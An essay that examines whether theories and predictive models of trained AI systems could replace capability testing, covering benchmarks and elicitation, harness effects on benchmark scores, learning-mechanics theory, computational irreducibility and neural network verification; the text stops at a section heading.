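# Can predictive models of a trained AI system replace testing its capabilities?

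## What it means to predict a capability instead of testing it

The capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are the things it can do when people give it suitable instructions, tools and time, such as translating a contract or finding a flaw in software. Developers learn about these capabilities mostly by testing, which is called capability evaluation. They run the finished system on a set of tasks, grade the results and infer from the grades what else it can do. A predictor, which may be a theory, a formula or a second program, instead gives the system's likely result on a task without anyone running the system on that task.

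People want predictors because tests cost money and because standard tests do not work for some capabilities. Harding and Sharadin (2024) give examples in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Novel mathematical discovery is hard to test because most people cannot do it and do not understand it well. Making new pathogens is hard to test because a system that could do it would be dangerous. Organising one particular person's calendar is too specific a task for anyone to write a test for it.

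### From recipe to weights

Most general-purpose systems are large language models. The core of each is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The system then adds that token to the list and repeats the process to generate longer text.

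The developer specifies the form of this function, called its architecture, but not the billions of numbers in it, called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A training program feeds the function existing text and measures the error between its scores for the next token and the token that actually came next. The program then uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights a little accordingly. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training reward answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check.

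The developer writes a training recipe that specifies the architecture, the data, the objective, the amount of computation and the procedure. Training then produces the weights. Nobody chooses them individually, and the recipe doesn't list what the finished system will be able to do.

Developers of payroll software can check the program against a specification, written beforehand, of what it must do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes making the forecasting of AI results its own research field, points out that general-purpose systems have no such specification. Developers often specify a task only by example and leave the system to learn the rest, as Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note in their encyclopedia entry *Evaluation*. They therefore find out what the system can do after they have built it, which is unusual for an engineered product.

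### Benchmarks and elicitation

Capabilities are usually tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Building one means deciding what counts as success, and that decision can be wrong. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on vases from the Yuan dynasty shows something about his ability to judge Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. In the same way, a benchmark of general film reviews may be a poor guide to how well a system will perform if it is going to be used on reviews of romantic comedies.

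A benchmark score also depends on the mix of tasks. If the testers add harder questions, the score drops even though the system hasn't changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use this to distinguish performance, which the benchmark records, from capability, which is a property of the system that the evaluator has to infer. For example, if a system can handle simple negation, filling the test with double negations lowers its performance but doesn't remove that capability.

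The inference is only as good as the elicitation, which is the effort to get the system to do its best. Elicitation covers the wording of the instructions, worked examples, tools, and sometimes a little further training. For example, asking a system to write out its reasoning before it answers improves results across many tasks. Further training technically produces a new system with new weights, but Harding and Sharadin still count it as indirect evidence about the old one, because if a tiny amount of training brings out a skill, the skill was probably there already.

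### When a system has a capability

A system has a capability only if it can succeed at the task reliably. Harding and Sharadin show this with an imaginary program that ignores its input and emits tokens at random. It will occasionally produce a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. The system need not succeed in every setup, though. A person who is good at judging porcelain still has that skill when the lights are too dim to use it.

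They suggest that practitioners already use "capability" to mean roughly reliable success in some setup, but they think this definition is still too generous. Suppose a user tells a system to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The system gives the right answer without doing any addition. In a real case, an older language system called BERT scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by applying crude rules such as checking how many words the two statements shared. When researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did worse.

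Their remedy is to add a condition. A system has a capability if there is some setup in which, across the relevant tasks, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying", without supposing that the system has a will. To test for it, an evaluator checks that the output changes when something that matters to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as "plus" replacing the plus sign. Output produced by the instruction to say 57 fails the first half of this test, because it stays the same when the numbers change. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail and counts successes among the rest.

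Let *p*(*B*) be the share of attempted tasks on which the system succeeds in setup *B*. The system has the capability if *p*(*B*) is high enough for at least one *B*. The threshold depends on what is at stake, and a high *p*(*B*) is weak evidence if the system attempts only a few tasks.

This makes predicting a capability harder than forecasting a score. The definition concerns the best setup, so an accurate forecast of how the system does with ordinary prompts may still miss the capability. Refusals also need separate treatment. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a system to decline harmful requests mostly changes how often it attempts them, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does attempt them. A predictor trained on many refusals would therefore forecast failure even where a cleverer prompt would get the system to succeed. The predictor must also cover near variants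 of a task, since performance on those distinguishes a system that can add from one that just says 57.

Testers can show that a system has a capability by finding one setup that elicits it, but to show that it lacks the capability, they would have to rule out every setup, including prompts nobody has thought of. They only ever try some of them. In principle, prediction has an advantage here, because a sound theory of the system might cover every setup at once.

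The account has a weakness, which its authors acknowledge. If refusal training is so thorough that no prompt gets the system to attempt hate speech, it may still be true that the system would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. One repair is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the system, meaning that the system has a real probability of producing it. A predictor would then have to estimate both how likely the attempt is and how it would turn out.

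### A score belongs to a system in a setup

Results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in 2026 showed how much the test setup matters. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. To play, a language system needs a harness, the software that shows it each state of the game and passes back its moves. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's systems, according to *Results*, the table kept by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

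| System | Best ARC-AGI-3 score (ARC Prize) | Standard harness (Faisal) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one column and behind it in the other, so we can't say which plays better without specifying the harness.

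The cause is mostly memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded the private reasoning of an earlier system, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the system had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

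OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs show the same effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives that system a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the system chooses to write down, and 99.9% in the adapted one. It also varied how much reasoning the system did before each move. In the standard harness this mattered enormously: scores ran from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the system did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). In the adapted harness every level of reasoning scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Somebody who had learned from the standard runs how reasoning affects the score would have been badly wrong about the adapted ones. (Each of these runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, which goes some way to explain the interest in predictors.)

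On Harding and Sharadin's account, the adapted score is the better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. They identify the system with its architecture and weights, treat everything around them as background conditions, and hold that a fair comparison gives each system the conditions in which it does best. ARC Prize has reasons for keeping the standard harness, which puts every company's system behind the same plain interface. A business that has already chosen its own software will care more about the score it would get with that software than about either of these. All three scores are legitimate things to forecast, and a forecast that omits the setup leaves unclear which one it predicts.

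### What predictors work from

A predictor can forecast how well a system will do a task without being able to do the task itself. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5%. One of them does worse as the road gets more winding, so a simple formula with a single variable forecasts its trips quite well, even though the formula cannot drive. Another has no pattern that anyone can easily find. A predictor also does not have to reproduce the system's output. For example, forecasting whether a marketing speech will persuade its audience does not require knowing the words in advance.

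Predictors differ in their inputs. Some use the training recipe, such as scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a system's error or score to its size, data or training computation. Some use past test results, such as an assessor, a program that learns from a system's record of successes and failures to estimate its chance of success on a new task. Others produce a mechanistic estimate by deducing the system's behaviour from the structure of its weights. Scaling laws and assessors both depend on earlier tests, of other systems or on other tasks, so neither could be built without testing.

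### What "replace" could mean

In the strongest sense, replacing testing means that nobody tests the system at all, and people decide whether to release it based on the prediction. In a more modest sense, evaluators test less, using the predictor for the easy cases or to choose the most informative tests. They might also test the system on some tasks and rely on a prediction for the rest. This last practice is already routine. Most capabilities have no benchmark of their own, and Harding and Sharadin observe that people use scores on broad multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers many subjects, as a stand-in for much narrower skills.

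The different meanings of predicting a capability instead of testing it are easy to confuse. A predictor that is right nine times out of ten could save a company most of its testing bill, but it would be a poor reason to skip testing whether a system can help someone make biological weapons.

There are three competing views on how far predictive models can replace testing. The first is that a complete theory of a system would make testing unnecessary, because the architecture and weights determine how the system computes its outputs, and a good enough theory could derive whatever they determine. The second is that some behaviour can be discovered only by running the system. The third is that models will reduce the number of tests AI systems need without eliminating them, as they have in engineering for aircraft and similar systems.

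The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Can a system surprise the people who fully understand it?
2. Does the way a system was trained determine what it can do?
3. Do results on some tasks predict results on others?
4. Can capabilities be computed from the weights more cheaply than they can be tested?
5. Can a prediction be trusted without tests to check it?

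## The case that a complete theory would make testing unnecessary

An AI system is a computation, and its developer has the whole of that computation on file. Nobody can say the same of a brain. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this contrast: researchers can measure, copy and alter the internal operations of a language system precisely, along with its entire training history. Some people conclude that testing is only a stopgap until somebody works out the theory. Their argument goes like this:

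1. A trained system is a fixed mathematical function. The same input always gives the same scores, and where the software picks the next token by chance, the scores fix the odds.
2. The developer can read every weight and knows the architecture and the surrounding software.
3. People can state a task, a setup and a grading rule just as exactly.
4. So facts that are already available settle how the system will do on every task in every setup, or at least how likely it is to succeed.
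5. A good enough theory can derive whatever the available facts settle.
6. So a good enough theory can give the system's result on any task without anybody running the system on it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher who works on the theory of training, states that in deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) "we already know the fundamental laws". Physicists, by contrast, had to infer the laws of physics from noisy measurements.

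The conclusion would be very useful if true, because a derivation could cover prompts that testers never try. Whether it is true depends mostly on premise 3, that people can state the task exactly, and premise 5, that a theory can derive whatever the facts determine.

### Solved games

Both premises hold for some board games. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) calls evaluation "white-box" when the evaluator works out a system's performance by analysing its algorithm, and "black-box" when the evaluator only observes its behaviour. An evaluator may want the system's average result over all the tasks, weighted by how often each comes up, or its lowest result on any task. White-box evaluators derive these numbers from the algorithm, while black-box evaluators estimate them from trials.

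Noughts and crosses is the simplest example. There are 255,168 possible games, few enough for a computer to go through them all. It labels every finished board as a win, a loss or a draw and then works backwards. A position is a win for the player about to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. This shows that the empty board is a draw. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Anyone who finds those rules in a program's code knows, without watching it play, that it will never lose.

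Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, which is too many to label one by one. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) reported a solution, the result of work that began in 1989. Starting from the end of the game, they labelled every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 39 trillion positions. Starting from the opening, they searched forward until each line of play reached a position they had already labelled. Captures are compulsory in draughts, so this happens fairly soon. They could also skip most lines, because to show that an opening move by Black doesn't win, they needed only one reply by White that holds the draw. The forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions.

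The result was an explicit strategy that never loses, with either colour, against any opponent. Matches had not been able to establish this. Marion Tinsley, the game's greatest player, narrowly beat the team's earlier program in 1992 and withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness, so nobody found out which was the better player. After 2007, nobody needed another match to know that a program following the strategy could not lose. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) did the same for Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions and is also a draw with perfect play.

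The draughts proof establishes the program's worst-case result. It doesn't show how often the program would beat a given person, and it doesn't even have to include the winning moves after an opponent's mistake. To derive the number of wins, an evaluator would also need the opponent's algorithm, which Hernández-Orallo calls a "double white-box" approach. This is a serious difficulty for premise 3, because a language system's results often depend on what a user types next or what a website returns, and nobody has the algorithm for those. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided needing the opponent's algorithm by allowing for every legal reply. They could do this because the rules of draughts define which replies are legal and who has won, but no such rules exist for giving good legal advice.

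Solved games are also unusual because the proof produced the strategy, so its makers knew from the start why it was safe. Training, by contrast, produces a strategy that nobody wrote. Hernández-Orallo thinks white-box evaluation becomes harder, and perhaps impossible, as systems grow more complex, which is why most evaluators now rely on behaviour.

### Learning mechanics

Fourteen researchers think theory can eventually explain trained networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a science called learning mechanics, modelled on the branches of physics that describe motion. They point out that the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule for updating the weights are all open to inspection. They describe the central challenge as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Billions of weights affect one another during training,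 and the data have no simple description.

They offer five lines of evidence that a theory is on its way:

- Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones. As the number of units in a layer goes to infinity, a theorist can describe the whole population of units and ignore what each one does, much as the gas laws ignore single molecules.
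- Some overall measurements follow simple laws. Scaling laws are the best known. Another concerns the curvature of the error as a function of the weights. In the simplest form of training, curvature rises until it reaches about 2 divided by the step size, and then stays there.
- Theorists have begun to explain the settings that developers used to tune by trial and error. Developers can now find a good step size on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one.
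- Networks with different designs often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point.

The exactly solved networks come closest to satisfying premise 5. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved a well-known one in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. An ordinary network multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and repeats this in each layer. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear function. With two tables of weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, it turns an input *x* into the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*, and training adjusts both tables to reduce the squared error.

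Suppose the network has to learn which properties each animal and plant has. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, which developers can arrange by preprocessing the data. The network can then learn only from the correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits these correlations into separate patterns called modes, each with a strength *s*. A strong mode might distinguish animals from plants, and a weak one might distinguish two kinds of bird.

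Let *u* be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far, which starts near zero and ends at *s*. For suitable starting weights the modes don't interfere with one another, and each obeys the equation

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

where *t* is training time and τ is a constant that depends on the step size. Progress is slow while *u* is close to zero, speeds up, and slows again as *u* approaches *s*. From the outside this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden gain. Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned half of a mode, starting from a small value *u*₀:

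*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln((*s* − *u*₀)/*u*₀)

The network therefore learns stronger modes first. If *u*₀ is 0.001, it has learned half of a mode of strength 2 by time 1.9τ and half of a mode of strength 1 by time 3.5τ. At 1.9τ, it has learned only about 4% of the weaker mode.

The mathematics also predicts what the network will have learned by the end of training. A network with ten units in its middle layer learns the ten strongest modes and no others, however long it trains. If the difference between two kinds of bird is the eleventh mode, we know without testing that the network will never learn it. In this simple setting, the theory can completely replace testing.

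Saxe and colleagues found that their curves fit reasonably well for linear networks with random starting weights and for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they expected the fit for the nonlinear network to depend on the problem. They also said linear networks do poorly on complex real-world problems, because stacking linear layers adds nothing to what a single layer can compute.

### Predicting networks that people use

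Kamb and Ganguli (2024) went beyond toy networks in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. If it learned to do this perfectly, it could only reproduce its training images, so the new images it makes must come from some limit on what it learns. Kamb and Ganguli identified two such limits in convolutional networks, a common design for image software. How each pixel changes depends only on nearby pixels, and the same rule applies everywhere in the image. They then derived a formula for the best possible noise remover under these limits. The formula uses the training images directly and needs no training.

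The formula builds new pictures as a patchwork of pieces from the training images. Given the same starting noise, it produced nearly the same picture as the trained network. On four collections of small images, the median *r*², a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect, was between 0.94 and 0.96. The formula also explained the familiar fault of people or animals having the wrong number of limbs. Late in the process, distant parts of the image no longer affect one another, so limbs can form in one part regardless of how many there are elsewhere.

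This is the best evidence for premise 5, because the formula predicts individual outputs and not just an average. But Kamb and Ganguli had to calibrate one quantity, the size of the neighbourhood that affects each pixel, instead of deriving it. Today's language systems also depend heavily on attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of the input affect one another. When Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with networks that also use attention, the median *r*² on one of the collections fell to about 0.77.

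For language, theorists can so far predict much less. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived how quickly a language system's error falls as its training text grows. They started from two facts about text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n* to the power −β. The remaining uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the reader sees more of the preceding text, roughly as *n* to the power −γ after *n* tokens. In a training set of *P* tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about 1/√*P*, so the system can learn only from stronger ones. It can therefore use preceding text only up to a distance that grows as *P* to the power 1/(2β). As a result, the avoidable part of the error falls as *P* to the power −γ/(2β).

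The prediction matched the results from small systems that the researchers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, without adjusting any number to make it fit. However, they had to use trained systems to measure γ, because counting every possible stretch of text is not feasible. They also predict only the average error on the next token, which doesn't establish whether the system can translate a contract.

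### The objections and the replies

One argument against Simon and colleagues' programme is that able people have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that there is now far more to measure and many more people measuring it, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. The reply is fair, but it shows only that past failure is weak evidence that no theory can be found.

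Another objection is that theorists understand only networks that are very primitive compared with large language systems. Simon and colleagues agree that extending the theory to language systems will be a "heavy lift". In the near term they hope for partial theories of the building blocks, such as rules for choosing the step size, which help people train systems but don't predict what a finished system can do.

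Some critics say the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues reply that both are necessary. Other critics expect AI to understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues think human experts are more likely to make the breakthroughs with AI's help, and add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves.

The objection that matters most for testing is that people care about a system's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to describe. Simon and colleagues answer by comparing learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the search for features and algorithms inside a trained network) to biology, and the study of a system's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three fields to be necessary, and they place learning mechanics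 farthest from the third. So the leading advocates of a theory of deep learning don't present it as a substitute for studying capabilities.

*Quick paper review*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, goes further. It argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms that any particular network has learned, and so can't be used to audit one rigorously. The post also criticizes the field for mostly explaining results that people already knew, with rules for scaling up the training settings as the main exception. That criticism was a little harsh even in April 2026, given Kamb and Ganguli's image predictions. The point about auditing is harder to answer, because Simon and colleagues don't try to describe individual networks in that detail.

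### What the theory would leave open

Simon and colleagues want a theory that describes "coarse aggregate statistics" and accurately predicts the average case. They say it should not try to describe everything, because a map at full resolution would be as large as the world.

If they succeed, developers could use their theory to answer some questions about capability. It could predict how much a system's average error will fall with twice the data. It might also predict the order in which a system learns broad kinds of skill, as the equation for linear networks does, or show that a network of a certain size can't learn some pattern at all. With these answers, a developer could skip many of the small training runs that now guide the design of large ones.

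Particular skills are different, because the average error may barely change when a system learns one. Suppose that one token in a million comes from text about making pathogens, and that the system's error on those tokens falls by 2 units as it masters the subject. The average error over all text then falls by 0.000002 units, so a forecast of the average would have to be accurate to the sixth decimal place to show the change. A theorist could try to predict the error on that subject separately, but that would require a theory of that part of the data, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their unsolved problems.

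A capability also depends on the system's best setup, and a theory of average behaviour on text like the training data doesn't identify that setup.

None of this refutes the six-step argument, which doesn't involve learning mechanics. Its defenders can say that a more detailed theory would do better, but they would then have to specify what a complete theory would cover.

### Three things that "complete" can mean

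A complete theory of training would predict a system's properties from its training recipe. The aim of learning mechanics is to do this at a coarse level.

Developers already have a complete description of a trained network's weights, but Lillicrap and Kording point out how little it helps. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students can understand every line. After training, the network has millions of weights, and although anyone can inspect all of them, nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to them.

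Complete human understanding would mean grasping how the weights produce the behaviour. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) borrow a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, by which people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Engineers understand fluids in this sense, because they can say a lot about a flow without simulating it. If simulation were the only way to predict what a network does, nobody would understand the network by this test. Understanding of language systems is still poor by the same standard. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

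Lillicrap and Kording doubt that full understanding is possible for systems with broad abilities. Noughts and crosses can be reduced to three rules because the game is simple. But most of what a capable network stores comes from the world, which is full of unrelated facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No short theory implies such facts, so none can contain what the network stores. Their argument is stronger against understanding than against prediction, since a predictor doesn't have to contain what the network stores.

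People can also rely on a derivation that nobody understands. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) gives a proof for a small version of chess, and a person can check that proof by hand. Nobody could check the draughts proof by hand, yet it supports the same kind of conclusion. A predictor for a language system might likewise be a program too complicated for anyone to follow.

Premise 2 is true because developers have a complete description of the weights, but premise 5 also requires a way to work out the results from the weights. It is always possible to do this by carrying out the system's own calculation on the task step by step, but that is the test itself, whether a computer does it or a person does it on paper. To replace testing, a theory has to provide another way to get the same answer, as the mathematics does for the linear network. The six steps don't show that a practical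 method of this kind exists for a large language system.

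## The case that some behaviour can only be learned by running the system

People can know every rule a system follows and still be unable to say what it will do. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996) (not the Simon of the learning mechanics paper) accepted that a simulation is no better than its assumptions and that a computer does only what its program tells it to do. He argued that people can still learn from running a simulation, because someone has to work out what the assumptions imply. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air, but they need a computer to find out what those equations imply for tomorrow's weather.

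Herbert Simon also described the early time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once. The engineers had only fragments of theory to guide them. Most of their predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate", and most of their designs had serious faults. So they built the systems, watched how they behaved and improved them in stages. Simon wrote that theory might have made these experiments unnecessary but didn't, and that he knew of no expert who could say in any detail how it might have.

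That history shows how weak the theory was at the time. A better theory might have made more accurate predictions, so people who think that some behaviour can only be learned by running the system need an argument that also applies to future theories.

### Systems with and without a shortcut

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram made the best-known argument of this kind. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with much less work than going through its steps. His standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind consists of a row of black or white cells and a rule that sets the colour of each cell in the next row based on the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours.

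Suppose the first row has one black cell, and someone wants to know the colour of the cell directly below it in row 1,000,000.

Under rule 161, a new cell is black if the two outer cells above it are both black, or if all three are white. The resulting pattern looks intricate, but *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) gives a simple formula for its centre column. The centre cell is white in rows 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling each time, and black in every other row. We can therefore find its colour in row 1,000,000 without computing the rows above. Halving 1,000,000 six times gives 15,625, an odd number greater than 1, so 1,000,000 isn't in the series and the cell is black.

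Rule 30 is just as short. If the cell above and to the left is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two cells above it is black. If the cell above and to the left is black, the new cell is black only when the other two are both white. This time the centre column looks like a series of coin flips, and nobody has found a formula for it. The direct method takes roughly *n*² cell updates to reach row *n*, or about a trillion for row 1,000,000. Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether any method needs fewer than about *n* steps. The question was still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an enthusiasts' website.

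Even Rule 30, the most famous example of irreducibility, has not been proved irreducible. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute a distant digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, which mathematicians had assumed was impossible. Wolfram points out that Plouffe's method still takes at least about *n* steps to reach digit *n*, so it saves less than it seems to. Even so, the assumption that Rule 30 has no shortcut could also turn out to be wrong.

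### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) turned a similar idea into a definition in *Weak Emergence*. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the system's starting conditions and the rule for its parts, but people can derive it only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly.

His main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. It is easy to see that a block of four live cells never changes, but the R pentomino, a pattern of only five cells, is much harder to predict. It spreads in all directions and throws off gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. Some patterns grow for ever, but people found by running the R pentomino that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

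Bedau holds that even a being with perfect knowledge and enormous speed would have to go through those steps. Critics such as Wilson have objected that the need for simulation is only a fact about what people can know, and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* tries to answer them by explaining it as a fact about the system. A developer without a shortcut can ignore this dispute, since they have to run the system either way.

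Showing that a property is weakly emergent is difficult in practice because it requires showing that no other derivation exists. For the R pentomino, Bedau claims only that nobody knows of one. The block and the R pentomino also obey the same rule, so whether people need to run a system depends on what they want to know about it. An AI system might be easy to predict on some tasks and impossible to predict on others.

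### Wolfram on neural networks

Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) applied irreducibility to AI. He replaced the neural network with a simpler system, a grid in which each cell follows one of two cellular automaton rules. The choice of rule at each position corresponds to a weight. To find a grid that would produce a pattern lasting exactly 50 steps, his program switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept the changes that didn't make the result worse.

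This crude form of training worked easily. Different runs produced different grids, and in most of them Wolfram could see no mechanism, only complicated behaviour that happened to last 50 steps. A person could have solved the problem neatly by placing a single cell with the second rule in the right position, but the random search usually missed this solution.

Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated computations that happen to work, so nobody should expect a general explanation of how a trained network works. He thinks that if developers want to know in advance what a system will be able to do, they have to build it out of computations that have shortcuts and give up much of its power.

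The experiments are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Wolfram infers irreducibility from how complicated the grids look, without proving that any of them lacks a shortcut, and he extends the conclusion from small grids to large networks by analogy. Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts the individual pictures that some trained image networks produce, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that training always leads to computations nobody can shorten.

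### What the theorems prove

Two theorems seem to offer stronger support. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the more general one in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it can add, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine whether any given program has it.

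The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for the ability to add. Given any program *P*, they could write a new program that runs *P* and then adds two numbers. The new program can add only if *P* stops, so the checker would reveal whether *P* stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Bedau draws a similar conclusion about the Game of Life. People can build a general-purpose computer out of Life patterns, so no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle down.

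Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones, as they did with the draughts program that never loses. Real AI systems also run for a bounded time. Developers limit the length of a language model's input and output, so an evaluator could in principle test every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody will ever do this, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

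In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved a theorem that does concern the amount of computation needed. They studied networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. An evaluator writes linear inequalities for the network's input and output, and asks whether any input satisfies them all. For a network that advises pilots, the evaluator might ask whether it can advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

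Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. People can check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem quickly, in this case by running the network once on the proposed input. A method that always found an answer quickly would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems, where researchers have found none, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

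The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each be 1 if some statement is true and 0 if it is false. Then

1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

equals 1 if at least one of the statements is true and 0 if none is, and a single ReLU can compute the maximum. A puzzle with many conditions of this kind becomes a network with many such units, and an input that makes every condition equal 1 solves the puzzle. Puzzles like these are NP-complete, so the question about networks must be at least as hard.

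This shows that some networks are hard to verify, but networks that encode difficult puzzles may be nothing like those developers train. Katz and colleagues found that real networks could be much easier to verify. They worked on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. The obvious method is to check every combination of on and off units separately, which gives 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their program, Reluplex, puts off splitting the problem into cases for as long as it can, and it often had to split on only about a tenth of the units.

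Reluplex proved, in less than eight hours of computing, that 42 of the networks never give the advice "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the program timed out on four more. Reluplex also found an input on which one network gave inconsistent advice, a fault that simulations had already suggested.

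*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that the number of cases can still explode but calls Reluplex promising in practice, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks. None of this shows that anyone could verify a large language system. A network with 300 units is tiny by comparison, and few of the tasks people give a language system can be written as inequalities.

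The hardness result doesn't favour testing either. The problem is hard because it covers every input in a region, and an evaluator who runs the network on a sample of those inputs hasn't solved it.

### Running a copy is a test

A copy of the weights and the surrounding software is a perfect model of the system, but running the copy on a task is still a test.

Unlike most scientific models, the copy is exact. Frigg and Reiss observe in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that scientists usually study a stand-in, such as a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel, and then have to argue that the real thing will behave in the same way. Evaluators who copy a system's weights don't need that argument for the system itself, but they do need it for the system's surroundings. If an evaluator puts the copy in charge of an imitation shop with imitation customers, the evaluator is testing the actual system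 but predicting how real customers would behave.

A predictor can therefore replace testing only if it is cheaper, earlier, safer or broader than running the system. A formula that costs nothing to apply is cheaper than a $50,000 benchmark run. A forecast based on the training recipe is available earlier, before there are any weights to run. A forecast of whether a system can design a pathogen is safer than a test, since a system that passes the test has produced the design. Katz and colleagues' proofs are broader, because they cover every input in a region, including those a tester would never have picked. They are not faster, though, since 110 hours is far longer than it takes to run such a small network once.

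Irreducibility matters mainly because, where it holds, nobody can get the exact result with much less computation than running the system takes. But people seldom need the exact result, which is the main reply to the argument that some behaviour can only be learned by running the system.

### Shares and single flips

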